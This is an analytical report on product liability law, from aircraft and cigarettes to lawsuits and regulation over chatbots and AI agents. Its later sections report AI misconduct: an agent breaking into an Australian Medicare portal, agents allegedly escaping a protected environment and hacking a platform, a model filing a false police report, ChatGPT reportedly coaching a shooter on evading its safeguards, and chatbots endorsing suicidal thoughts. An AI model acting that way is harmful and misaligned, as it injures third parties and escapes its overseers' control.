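In their 2008 working paper, an earlier version with the same title, Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 aircraft and followed their accident records from 1982 to 2003. After 1994, planes over the 18-year age limit had about 11% fewer accidents than predicted from their own earlier record and that of younger planes. Planes that turned 18 in later years showed almost the same drop. The drop disappeared when the analysis was rerun as if the law had passed in 1987, so ageing alone probably did not cause it.

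Pilots and owners also seem to have changed their behaviour, retiring old planes sooner and flying less at night. To see whether they took other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since these should be as likely to happen to careful pilots as to careless ones. In those accidents, pilots of planes whose manufacturers were exempt from liability were more likely to be wearing seat belts, to have filed a flight plan and to have had a recent inspection.

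The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the working paper, only minor accidents fell, and they made up 12% of the total, so they would have had to disappear almost completely to explain the result. Helland and Tabarrok thought that drop was too large. The working paper's estimate of 58 fewer deaths a year is doubtful because it assumes that fatal accidents fell too. The published version reports that both minor and major accidents fell when no mechanical failure was involved, which is easier to believe.

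This supports makers who argue that compensation can make users careless. But it does not show that products stay just as safe when their makers are freed from liability, because the manufacturers had finished designing these planes at least 18 years earlier. Helland and Tabarrok chose the case because the fixed design let them study users. They also doubt that the result applies widely, because pilots have training, a lot of safety information and strict rules to follow, and most users of other products have much less.

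Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that rising liability costs reduced sales of new small aircraft by 90%, and conclude that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Recessions and a glut of used planes also hurt sales in those years, so liability may be only partly responsible. Still, a rule that makes new products safer can do harm if it also makes them so expensive that people keep their old ones.

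Drivers may respond to liability rules too. In 1989 the economist Michelle White studied rear-end car accidents and found that drivers had weaker incentives to take care under comparative negligence than under contributory negligence. In the standard model the two rules work equally well, so her result suggests that dividing the loss can weaken care in practice.

Contributory negligence is harsh on careless victims, which gives every driver a reason to be careful, since a driver who causes one crash may be the victim in the next. The rule would not necessarily make products safer, because manufacturers are almost never the victims of their own products and it would be harsh only on their customers.

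### Liability and new products

A firm that expects to pay for injuries can invest in a safer design or stop selling the product. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found signs of both among American manufacturers. At low to moderate liability costs, firms with higher costs introduced more new products, but at very high costs the relationship reversed. At the average level, liability raised research and development intensity by 15%. Liability was linked more to research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were trying to design out dangers.

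Research spending is only a rough guide to safety, because a firm may spend the money on making its product faster or cheaper. Rose-Ackerman (1994), in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, judged the evidence on liability and innovation inconclusive and warned against relying on anecdotes.

Medical implants show what can happen when liability is very high compared with what a firm earns. In the 1980s, a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants coated with a material containing Teflon. Many of the implants broke down, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon and earned very little from each implant. DuPont won nearly all of the cases but spent heavily defending them. It and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

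Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that a rise in suppliers' liability risk caused a large drop in medical implant innovation. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers (the plastics used in implants) did not change significantly. This makes sense because a large chemical company can stop serving one small group of customers and keep inventing for the others. The implant makers had no alternative, and neither did patients who might have benefited from a better implant.

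In another paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo studied lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices. After a lawsuit, the defendants introduced fewer new products, and so did other firms selling the same type of device. The firms' patenting did not fall, and neither did the number of new products in other categories. The firms apparently kept inventing but became more reluctant to launch products in the affected category.

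Liability protected patients if the devices it kept off the market would have injured them, but harmed patients if those devices would have replaced older, more dangerous ones. Counts of patents and products cannot distinguish between these possibilities, which is a serious gap in this research.

### Cigarettes that go out by themselves

A cigarette left burning on a sofa or mattress can start a fire hours later. In 2001 such fires killed 830 people in the United States, not counting firefighters, and injured 1,770, according to *"Fire Safer" Cigarettes* (Alpert, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005). About two in five victims were residents of the building other than the smoker, often young children or elderly people.

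Cigarette companies could blame fires on careless smokers who fell asleep, and they could also blame the furniture. In The World's *Tobacco industry linked to proliferation of flame retardants in American homes* (2012), Patricia Callahan, a Chicago Tribune reporter who investigated the industry's campaign, said that the companies did not deny that cigarettes cause fires but argued that flame-retardant furniture was the better solution. Peter Sparber, a former tobacco executive, worked inside the National Association of State Fire Marshals and supplied its members with talking points, so the argument seemed to come from people who fight fires.

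The argument was partly true, since a cigarette has to ignite something else to start a house fire. California set a flammability rule for furniture in 1975, and manufacturers elsewhere largely followed it. But many met the rule by adding chemicals that later turned up in household dust and children's bodies. Researchers have linked these chemicals to cancer and fertility problems. A fire scientist whose work the chemical industry had cited told Callahan that the amounts used in household furniture were useless. The cigarette companies had helped shift the burden of preventing these fires onto furniture makers and families, and the families may have got little protection from it.

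Congress considered regulating cigarettes as a fire hazard for 25 years. Joseph Moakley, a Massachusetts congressman, introduced a bill to do this in 1979 after a fire in his district killed five children and their parents. The bill failed, and Congress instead ordered a study in 1984. The study group, four of whose fifteen members came from the tobacco industry's lobbying organisation, concluded in 1987 that a less fire-prone cigarette was technically feasible. A 1990 law funded a test method but still gave no agency the power to require anything. Internal documents later showed that the industry had developed such a cigarette years earlier, while telling the public that it was not feasible.

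New York finally acted alone. Since June 2004, a cigarette brand can be sold there only if at most a quarter of its cigarettes burn to the end when testers leave them lit on layers of filter paper. Manufacturers met the rule by adding thin bands of extra paper, which reduce the air reaching the burning tip.

Alpert and colleagues bought five popular brands in three states a few months later and tested them.

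| | New York | Massachusetts and California |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes that burned to the end | 10% | 99.8% |

The same companies were selling a less fire-prone cigarette in Albany and the old kind in Boston, and the price in Albany was no higher. Cigarette sales did not change, although a convenience-store association had predicted a 40% fall. Levels of 14 toxic compounds in the smoke were no different, and levels of five others were slightly higher in the Albany cigarettes. A foundation that campaigns against smoking paid for the research, but a gap as wide as the one in the table would be hard to attribute to the funding.

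The comparison is unusually informative because the law was the main difference between the two states. Smokers in Boston were presumably about as careless as smokers in Albany, and the companies knew how to make both versions. By 2011 every state had a similar rule.

### Whether the new cigarettes prevented fires

Researchers agree much less about whether the redesign saved lives. In *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths*, Yau and Marshall (2014) found that home fire deaths were 19% lower after states adopted the rule. But smoking materials caused only about 23% of home fire deaths in 2010. The rule could explain the whole drop only if it prevented roughly four out of five smoking-related deaths, but up to a quarter of approved cigarettes can still burn to the end in the test. Yau and Marshall acknowledge that other changes, such as less smoking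 and more smoke alarms, could have contributed.

Bonander, Jakobsson and Nilson (2017), in *Are fire safe cigarettes actually fire safe?*, tried to remove those trends by comparing states that adopted the rule in different years. They found no statistically significant effect on total fire deaths or the number of cigarette fires. Deaths in cigarette fires seemed to fall in some of their calculations, but not when they allowed each state its own trend.

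This is weaker evidence that the rule failed than it may seem. The study's estimates leaned towards a fall of about 5% in all fire deaths. If cigarettes cause a little under a quarter of those deaths, a 5% fall would mean that the rule prevented about a fifth of deaths from cigarette fires, or roughly 100 a year. That would be a large benefit from adding strips of paper to cigarettes, but it is too small for the study to distinguish from no effect. Fire departments also failed to record a cause for more than half of the fatal fires.

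Other results point to a modest benefit. *The impact of state fire safe cigarette policies on fire fatalities* found that the state laws reduced both smoking-related fires and deaths. *The Impact of Reduced Fire Risk Cigarettes Regulation on Residential Fire Incidents* (Ghassempour, Tannous and colleagues, 2022) found that fires from smoking materials fell by 8% (margin of error 1% to 14%) in the Australian state of New South Wales after a similar rule. Fires that spread beyond the room where they started fell by 22%. Deaths did not change significantly, but only 13 people died in such fires in ten years, so the study could have missed even a large improvement. The rule covered the whole country at once, leaving no similar state for comparison.

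The laboratory test may be part of the problem, because it burns cigarettes on filter paper instead of furniture. *Fire safety of fire-safe cigarettes* (Kobes, 2017), a review for the Dutch fire service, describes Swedish experiments in which 68% of approved cigarettes burned to the end on upholstery. On one common combination of cotton and foam, approved cigarettes did about as much damage as the old kind, although they burned for an average of 13 minutes instead of 20. The American institute that developed the test had earlier found that cigarettes that did well on it were also less likely to ignite real furniture, so the laboratory evidence conflicts too.

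The rule changed the design of cigarettes within months, after decades of blaming smokers had failed to do so. The rule probably prevented some fires, but far fewer than early claims suggested. Testing cigarettes on sofas might have made it prevent more.

The furniture industry has since used the same argument about cigarettes. Kobes notes that European furniture manufacturers who oppose flame retardants now list self-extinguishing cigarettes among the better ways to prevent fires. They have a good point about the chemicals, but if the cigarettes are not very effective, each industry is relying on a safeguard in the other's product that may not work.

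### Firearms after the immunity law

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the 2005 immunity law on gun designs or injuries. Such a study would be hard to do because the law took effect everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected states for comparison. Many states had already restricted lawsuits against gun makers, but manufacturers sell mostly the same models nationwide, so differences in state law would rarely affect gun designs. The federal ban on certain semi-automatic rifles had also expired a year earlier, which complicates before-and-after comparisons.

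A good test of the law's effect on safety would compare how many new pistol models had features that prevent accidents, such as a device that stops the gun from firing without a magazine, in the years before and after it passed. A count of gun deaths would be less useful because most are suicides and murders, and makers almost never paid for those before 2005. The law mostly removed the risk of future liability rather than existing costs, and the threat of lawsuits had already led Smith & Wesson to promise changes. Without data on safety features, neither the industry nor its critics can claim that the record proves them right about safety.

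### Whether product liability is worth its cost

In 2010 Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in the Harvard Law Review that product liability may do more harm than good for many widely sold products. Customers avoid products they hear are dangerous, and regulators can set standards, so firms already have strong reasons to be careful. Many victims have health insurance or other cover. Lawsuits add some benefit, but Polinsky and Shavell estimated that for each dollar that reaches a victim, about another dollar is spent on legal and administrative expenses. They also found little statistical evidence that product liability had reduced accidents.

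John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two law professors, replied that a lack of evidence does not show that liability has no effect, especially when so few people have measured it. They thought Polinsky and Shavell expected too much of markets and regulators, because information about a danger often reaches them late. They also objected to judging the law only by its effect on accidents and costs. In their view, anyone injured by a defective product has a right to hold the maker to account, and that right has value even if later products are no safer.

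The cigarette-fire case partly supports each side. Cigarettes are widely sold, yet customers did not demand a safer one, perhaps because many of the victims were people other than the smoker. Federal regulators had no power to require one. Customer demand and regulation, Polinsky and Shavell's two substitutes for liability, therefore both failed for decades. But lawsuits had not changed the cigarette either, and a short state regulation eventually did so at little cost.

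Their argument is strongest where buyers can learn about a danger before it hurts them and an effective regulator oversees the product. Car buyers can look up crash-test ratings, but smokers in the 1950s could not look up what the tobacco companies' own scientists believed, and many of the companies' internal documents became public only because of lawsuits. The value of liability therefore depends partly on how much the maker knows that others don't.

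### What carries over to AI

Congress could end a manufacturer's liability for a 20-year-old plane without making its design any worse, because the design was already finished. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep changing it, and can withdraw an old version, which a plane maker can't do with a plane someone owns. Freeing the company from liability for an older version would therefore reduce its reason to fix or withdraw that version while people are still using it.

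Pilots became more careful partly because they could take useful precautions, such as getting an inspection or staying on the ground at night. Chatbot users have fewer options. They can check an important answer with a doctor, but they cannot inspect the model or find out whether last week's update made it worse at handling a crisis. Making users bear more of the cost would probably increase their caution less than it increased pilots' caution.

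A chatbot company can also check how a safeguard performs in a sample of real conversations, with protections for privacy. Philip Morris had no comparable way to see where its lit cigarettes were dropped, so regulators relied on tests that burned them on filter paper. An AI regulator could require a safeguard to work in actual use as well as pass a standard test. If the test were the only requirement, a developer might train its model just to pass it.

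The implant case is a warning that liability can also drive suppliers away from useful products. A developer that earns a few cents from each medical question could decide that one lawsuit would cost more than the business is worth, and refuse to supply companies that build health tools. Some of those tools would have hurt people, but others would have helped patients who have no doctor to ask. Unlike DuPont, the developer could cut off only the customers who use its model dangerously.

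Researchers will find it hard to measure how liability rules affect chatbot safety if developers release the same version everywhere. New York's rule was easy to evaluate because the same brand of cigarette differed between two neighbouring states. If states adopt different rules for chatbots and developers respond with different versions, outsiders could run the same prompts in both places and see within days how the law had changed the product.

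## The arguments of AI developers

AI developers answer lawsuits much as cigarette and gun makers did, by blaming the user, the people around the user, or a criminal. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on how to divide fault between a chatbot's developer and its user. Several states have sued OpenAI over what it told the public, and a user's mistakes matter less in those cases. AI agents have begun to harm strangers without anyone telling them to, which leaves developers with fewer people to blame.

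### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, with claims including wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated their son from the people who loved him and become his suicide coach, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

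In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. To the extent that anything had, OpenAI blamed the teenager's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to Futurism. Carrier Management reported that OpenAI's lawyers wrote that Raine had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that it had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The lawyers added that he said he had asked people around him for help and been ignored.

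OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. It argued that Section 230 barred the family's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". He objected most to OpenAI's claim that Raine broke the rules, saying that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI replies in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats and that the court needs the full picture.

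Part of OpenAI's answer is routine, since defendants usually list every possible defence early because they may lose the right to raise one they leave out. OpenAI also blames misuse "in whole or in part". It would owe nothing if misuse was the whole cause, but if misuse was only part of the cause, California's pure comparative negligence rule would reduce the award by Raine's percentage of fault, however high.

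The most important word in the list is "unforeseeable", because in California misuse releases a maker completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have expected it. OpenAI will struggle to show that, since it had a rule against conversations about suicide. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate came after Raine's death, so it does not prove what OpenAI knew earlier, but such conversations were presumably already common.

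The terms of use are a weak defence for a similar reason. Like a "no unsupervised children" sign beside the unfenced hotel pool, they only work if people obey them. A suicidal teenager is among the people least likely to do so, and OpenAI did not verify its users' ages at the time.

The 100 referrals could help either side, because they suggest both that a safeguard worked many times and that the software detected the danger many times and then continued the conversation. A jury would need to know what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals, which is why the two sides have argued about who is quoting the chats fairly.

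Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to whether he would have died anyway, but they do not show that he misused the product. OpenAI will also not have a defence based on earlier suicidal thoughts in every case. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit on behalf of the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause, but no court has tested those claims.

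### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026, a California court ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The proceeding, No. 5431, is in San Francisco and includes the Raine case. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and worsened users' mental health. Tech Justice Law expects the Habib case to join the proceeding.

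Coordination lets one judge decide questions the cases share, such as what OpenAI knew about its GPT-4o model. Each family can still ask for its own trial, because coordination does not merge their claims as a class action would. But separate trials are slow, and many families may never reach a jury, as happened to most of the Florida smokers.

OpenAI asked a federal court to wait for the state courts before proceeding with a related suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports his reasoning that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and about harm to others. A defense that defeats one kind of claim may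 therefore not defeat the other.

### Character.AI and free speech

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Character.AI's main defence was that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. This argument differs from blaming the user because it could let the company escape liability even if everyone agreed that the chatbot had caused the death.

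Google used a version of the shared-responsibility argument, saying that another company had made the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims against both companies proceed, as Harrison Dupré reported. The judge was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage.

George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) highlights another part of the ruling, that the app may count as a product, not only a service or a form of expression. That would make strict liability possible, but other courts may disagree. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, notes that courts have typically treated software as a service.

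Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, without disclosing the terms. The settlements spared the families a trial, but also prevented a jury from dividing the fault and an appeals court from reviewing the ruling.

### Two shootings and the duty to warn

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. A company spokesman replied that ChatGPT had given "factual responses" that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged a crime (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says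 ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has since told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI.

The argument about public sources is partly convincing, since nobody would sue a library because a murderer had read its books. But a chatbot, unlike a library, processes all of a user's questions together and writes an answer to fit them.

OpenAI faces a harder case over Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people and injured dozens in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account eight months earlier, after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated calling the police and decided not to, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). She later opened a second account. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. Victims, their families and the province are suing.

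On 7 December OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss these suits too, arguing that it does not have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. American law usually does not require anyone to stop one person from harming another, and therapists are a well-known exception. But the general rule protects people who merely fail to act. The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding the shooter through ChatGPT's answers, and a company that contributed to a danger cannot rely on the rule as easily.

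OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. As in Raine's case, these numbers are evidence of both a working safeguard and repeated warnings. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that, according to *Mother Jones*, ChatGPT advised her on getting around its safeguards. If so, OpenAI cannot fairly hold her solely responsible for evading its rules.

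A good argument against a broad duty to warn is that most warnings would be false. If 1,000 of a billion users were planning an attack, and a detection system caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others, police would receive 900 correct warnings and about 100,000 false ones. Police would visit many innocent people, and others would stop asking a chatbot for help with violent thoughts. The argument is much weaker once trained staff have read a conversation and found it alarming enough to ban the account. A duty limited to those cases would produce far fewer false alarms, though it might tempt companies to review fewer conversations.

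The public will soon see more of this evidence. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all the shooter's conversations sealed, and allowed only narrow redactions of material such as guidance on making weapons. The parties are still negotiating over the complete logs. Chat logs may matter as much in these cases as internal documents did in the tobacco trials, but they could also support OpenAI's claim that the plaintiffs quoted them selectively.

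### What OpenAI told parents

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. In September its attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds more safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states cite, among other things, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app. They also accuse it of designing models that flatter users and build dependency, and of collecting children's data without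 proper consent.

These suits make it harder to blame the user. In a deception case, a court mainly asks what the company said and whether those statements were likely to mislead people. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, there is no individual child or family to blame, and a state can seek penalties as well as compensation. Florida's law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted 100,000 teenagers' accounts as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion.

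The suits also weaken OpenAI's argument about parental permission. A parent who allows a child to use ChatGPT because OpenAI called it suitable has not accepted risks that the company concealed. Florida's highest court reasoned similarly when it held that reliance on a cigarette company's deception should not reduce the Schoeff family's compensation.

OpenAI can argue that phrases like "trustworthy and reliable" are too general to mislead anyone, or that it disclosed the chatbot's limits. In the Raine case, it cited its term against relying on its output "as a sole source of truth", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. The states will presumably reply that parents see the age rating and rarely read the terms.

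A company can also avoid deception claims by promising less, without making its product any safer. That would at least give parents more accurate information. But if every developer did it, parents would have no safety promises to compare, and a developer with a safer chatbot would find it harder to win their business.

### How other developers assign responsibility

Other developers also publish rules that put duties on users and business customers. Anthropic limits its Claude app to adults. Its 2025 usage policy tells businesses that offer the public advice in areas such as health or law to have a qualified professional review that advice. This division of work is reasonable because a clinic knows more about its patients than Anthropic does, but it protects patients only if the clinic follows the rule.

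Meta bans illegal uses of the Llama models it has released for download, but it cannot see what people do with a copy on their own computers.

Elon Musk's company xAI has blamed users more bluntly. In January 2026 people were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The users deserved blame, but xAI could refuse their requests because Grok produced the images on the company's servers. xAI later restricted such requests.

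OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it enforces its policies "not just through terms and policies, but also through technical systems". Here the company accepted that a rule for users is only the beginning of a safeguard, which makes this a better account of a chatbot company's role than the one its lawyers gave in the Raine case.

### New rules on dividing fault

The European Union's new product liability directive applies from 9 December 2026. If a case like Raine's arose there, the developer could still blame the teenager, but it would gain nothing by showing that other people had ignored his cries for help. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. It also holds a maker responsible for defects that its software updates introduce after the sale, which is relevant to a chatbot that changes every few weeks.

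Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and they can blame other people. The law therefore stops defendants from assigning fault to a machine that cannot pay, but it does not guarantee that the company will bear the share of fault that would have gone to the machine. In the mock-juror experiment, some participants moved that share to the user or the victim.

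Colorado's 2026 law on discrimination cases addresses how to divide blame between developers and deployers. For a job applicant who suffered discrimination, the division matters most if the deployer goes bankrupt and the developer owes only its own share.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 take opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers over AI systems under federal product liability rules and would restrict contract terms that waive a developer's liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish technical details about the systems' design and limits.

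The RISE Act reflects a careful version of the shared-responsibility argument because it relies on professionals to catch errors. A radiologist can check an AI system's reading against the scan in a way that a teenager cannot check a chatbot. But suppose a system misses one tumour in 50, and hurried radiologists catch only half of those misses. The developer may be able to prevent the rest more cheaply than thousands of radiologists could, and immunity would remove its legal incentive to do so.

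### Protection in return for audits

In 2025 Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, proposed a broader scheme in which private organisations, licensed and supervised by the government, would set safety standards for leading AI developers and check that they follow them. Joining would be voluntary, but developers that joined and met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

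Ball argues that lawsuits are poorly suited to governing a technology with so many uses. A court considers one injury, often years later, and a developer may not be able to tell from the ruling what to do about the next model. A developer that fears unpredictable damages awards may block useful answers along with dangerous ones. Specialist auditors could examine a model before anyone is hurt and update their standards as models change.

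The exchange could make products safer if liability is weak to begin with. A standard could require a worthwhile safeguard that the developer had not installed despite the threat of lawsuits.

The result depends on how good the standards are. Auditors can check whether a developer tested its model for a known danger, but they may miss a danger that only the developer's staff suspect. Developers could also choose the most lenient organisation, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball answers that the government could withdraw a lax organisation's licence, but this would work only if officials noticed in time and were willing to act.

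Immunity for developers could leave victims with nothing when the person who misused the model has disappeared. A fund paid for by developers could compensate these victims.

The word "misuse" would also cause disputes. OpenAI applied it to a suicidal teenager's conversations with its product, though he used the product much as it was designed to be used. Under a definition that broad, the protection could cover many of the cases now in California's courts. Limiting the protection to cases where users deliberately harm other people would fit Ball's argument better, since someone other than the developer most clearly did wrong in those cases.

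### When an agent acts without instruction

An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, for example by running code or using websites. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

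Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four advocacy groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, lists several other such cases. It alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI found out days later. It also cites a news report that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

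In these cases, the developer has few of the usual people to blame. Nobody misused the agent, and no criminal gave it orders. If the agent was working for a customer, the developer could call the customer's instructions careless, but the customer asked only for health statistics, not for a break-in. If the agent was running in the developer's own test, there was no customer to blame. California's law also stops the developer from blaming the agent.

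The developer can still blame the victim for poor security. A human burglar usually cannot reduce what he owes because the owner left a window open, since comparative negligence generally does not excuse deliberate wrongs. But the law does not treat an AI agent as having intentions, so the victim would probably have to sue the developer for negligence. The victim's poor security could then reduce the damages, and the developer could owe less than a burglar who did the same thing.

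Strict liability would avoid much of that problem. Database owners already have good reasons to guard against human hackers, so full compensation would probably not make them careless. The developer chooses how to train the agent, what it can access and how closely to monitor it. Developers could say that the first break-ins were unforeseeable, but they could hardly say the same about later ones.

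Even full liability would give developers little incentive to improve safety when the damage is small. If the Medicare breach cost Australia $500,000 to investigate, paying that sum would barely affect OpenAI, although the same behaviour could be disastrous in a hospital's control system. The European directive would not help a government agency either, because only individuals can claim compensation under it.

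The three-month delay is also a reason not to rely on compensation alone, because victims cannot sue over a break-in they have not heard about. A law could require developers to report such incidents within days and fine them for staying silent, regardless of the damage caused. Some plaintiffs are already trying to change developers' conduct without waiting for a large loss. The advocacy groups want court orders instead of money, and Iowa's suit includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents.

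## Changes in chatbots under legal pressure

AI developers have changed their chatbots many times since August 2025 while denying in court that they were to blame for users' deaths. Lawsuits and threats of new laws probably brought many of these changes forward. But OpenAI had started some of the work before the Raine family sued, and Anthropic, which faced no comparable suit, made similar improvements. OpenAI's own tests showed much better replies to people in distress, while the few outside tests gave mixed results.

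### Events and changes since August 2025

Each row pairs a change with a legal or political event close to it in time. The event may not have caused the change.

| Event | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025: a US senator investigates Meta over its chatbots' conversations with children | August 2025: Meta starts training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers | Model behaviour |
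| 26 August 2025: the Raine family sues OpenAI | 29 September 2025: OpenAI launches parental controls | User-side tool |
| 16 September 2025: bereaved parents testify to the Senate | 3 October 2025: OpenAI updates how GPT-5 replies to people in distress | Model behaviour |
| 28 October 2025: senators propose banning AI companions for minors | 25 November 2025: Character.AI finishes removing open-ended chat for under-18s | Default protection |
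| 6 November 2025: seven more suits against OpenAI | 18 December 2025: OpenAI publishes under-18 principles and a family guide | Model behaviour; education and partnerships |
| No comparable suit against Anthropic | 18 December 2025: Anthropic describes a system that shows crisis resources when a Claude user seems suicidal | Default protection |
| 1 January 2026: California's law on companion chatbots takes effect | 20 January 2026: OpenAI begins estimating users' ages | Default protection |
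| February 2026: New Mexico's case against Meta goes to trial | January 2026: Meta announces a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters | Default protection |
| Continuing suits over GPT-4o | 13 February 2026: OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Model behaviour |
| February 2026: Canada threatens legislation after the Tumbler Ridge shooting | 26 February 2026: OpenAI reveals looser criteria for calling the police and promises further changes | Default protection |
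| February 2026: a court coordinates the California suits | 7 May 2026: OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact | User-side tool |
| April 2026: a judge refuses to pause a suit over a murder and suicide | 14 May 2026: OpenAI describes safety notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next | Model behaviour |
| June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI | 18 August 2026: OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Default protection |
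| 14 October 2026: eight more states sue OpenAI | 30 October 2026: OpenAI announces limits on details about weapons and past attacks, to arrive over the following weeks | Model behaviour |
| Continuing state suits | 16 November 2026: OpenAI releases a tool for detecting child sexual abuse images, with resources for other developers | Education and partnerships |

Character.AI made the most drastic change. Thirteen months after Megan Garcia sued, it stopped offering minors its main product, open-ended conversation with invented characters.

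Some of OpenAI's protections for teenagers first depended on parents and later became automatic. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) promised teenagers less graphic content, fewer viral challenges and less romantic role-play once they had linked their account to a parent's. Less than four months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) extended nearly the same protections to any account that seemed to belong to a minor. OpenAI had mostly needed parents to tell it the child's age. Once it could estimate age from when and how someone used ChatGPT, it could protect teenagers whose parents did nothing. However, outside testers later found that the system missed minors in adult accounts.

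The retirement of GPT-4o is harder to explain. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI first removed the model in August 2025 but restored it within 24 hours after paying customers objected. As with Smith & Wesson's agreement, customers resisted a change the company considered safer. OpenAI (2026) attributed the final retirement to low use, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But use was low partly because OpenAI offered the model only to paying customers. An AI-written summary, OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), links the retirement to eight lawsuits. That is plausible, but OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o to software developers, and it would have had reason to stop if it were mainly worried about being sued.

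### When OpenAI calls the police

In August 2025 OpenAI said its reviewers might tell the police about imminent threats to other people. It said it did not report users who might harm themselves, to respect their privacy. Two months earlier, staff had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account without reporting it, because they had not seen "credible and imminent planning".

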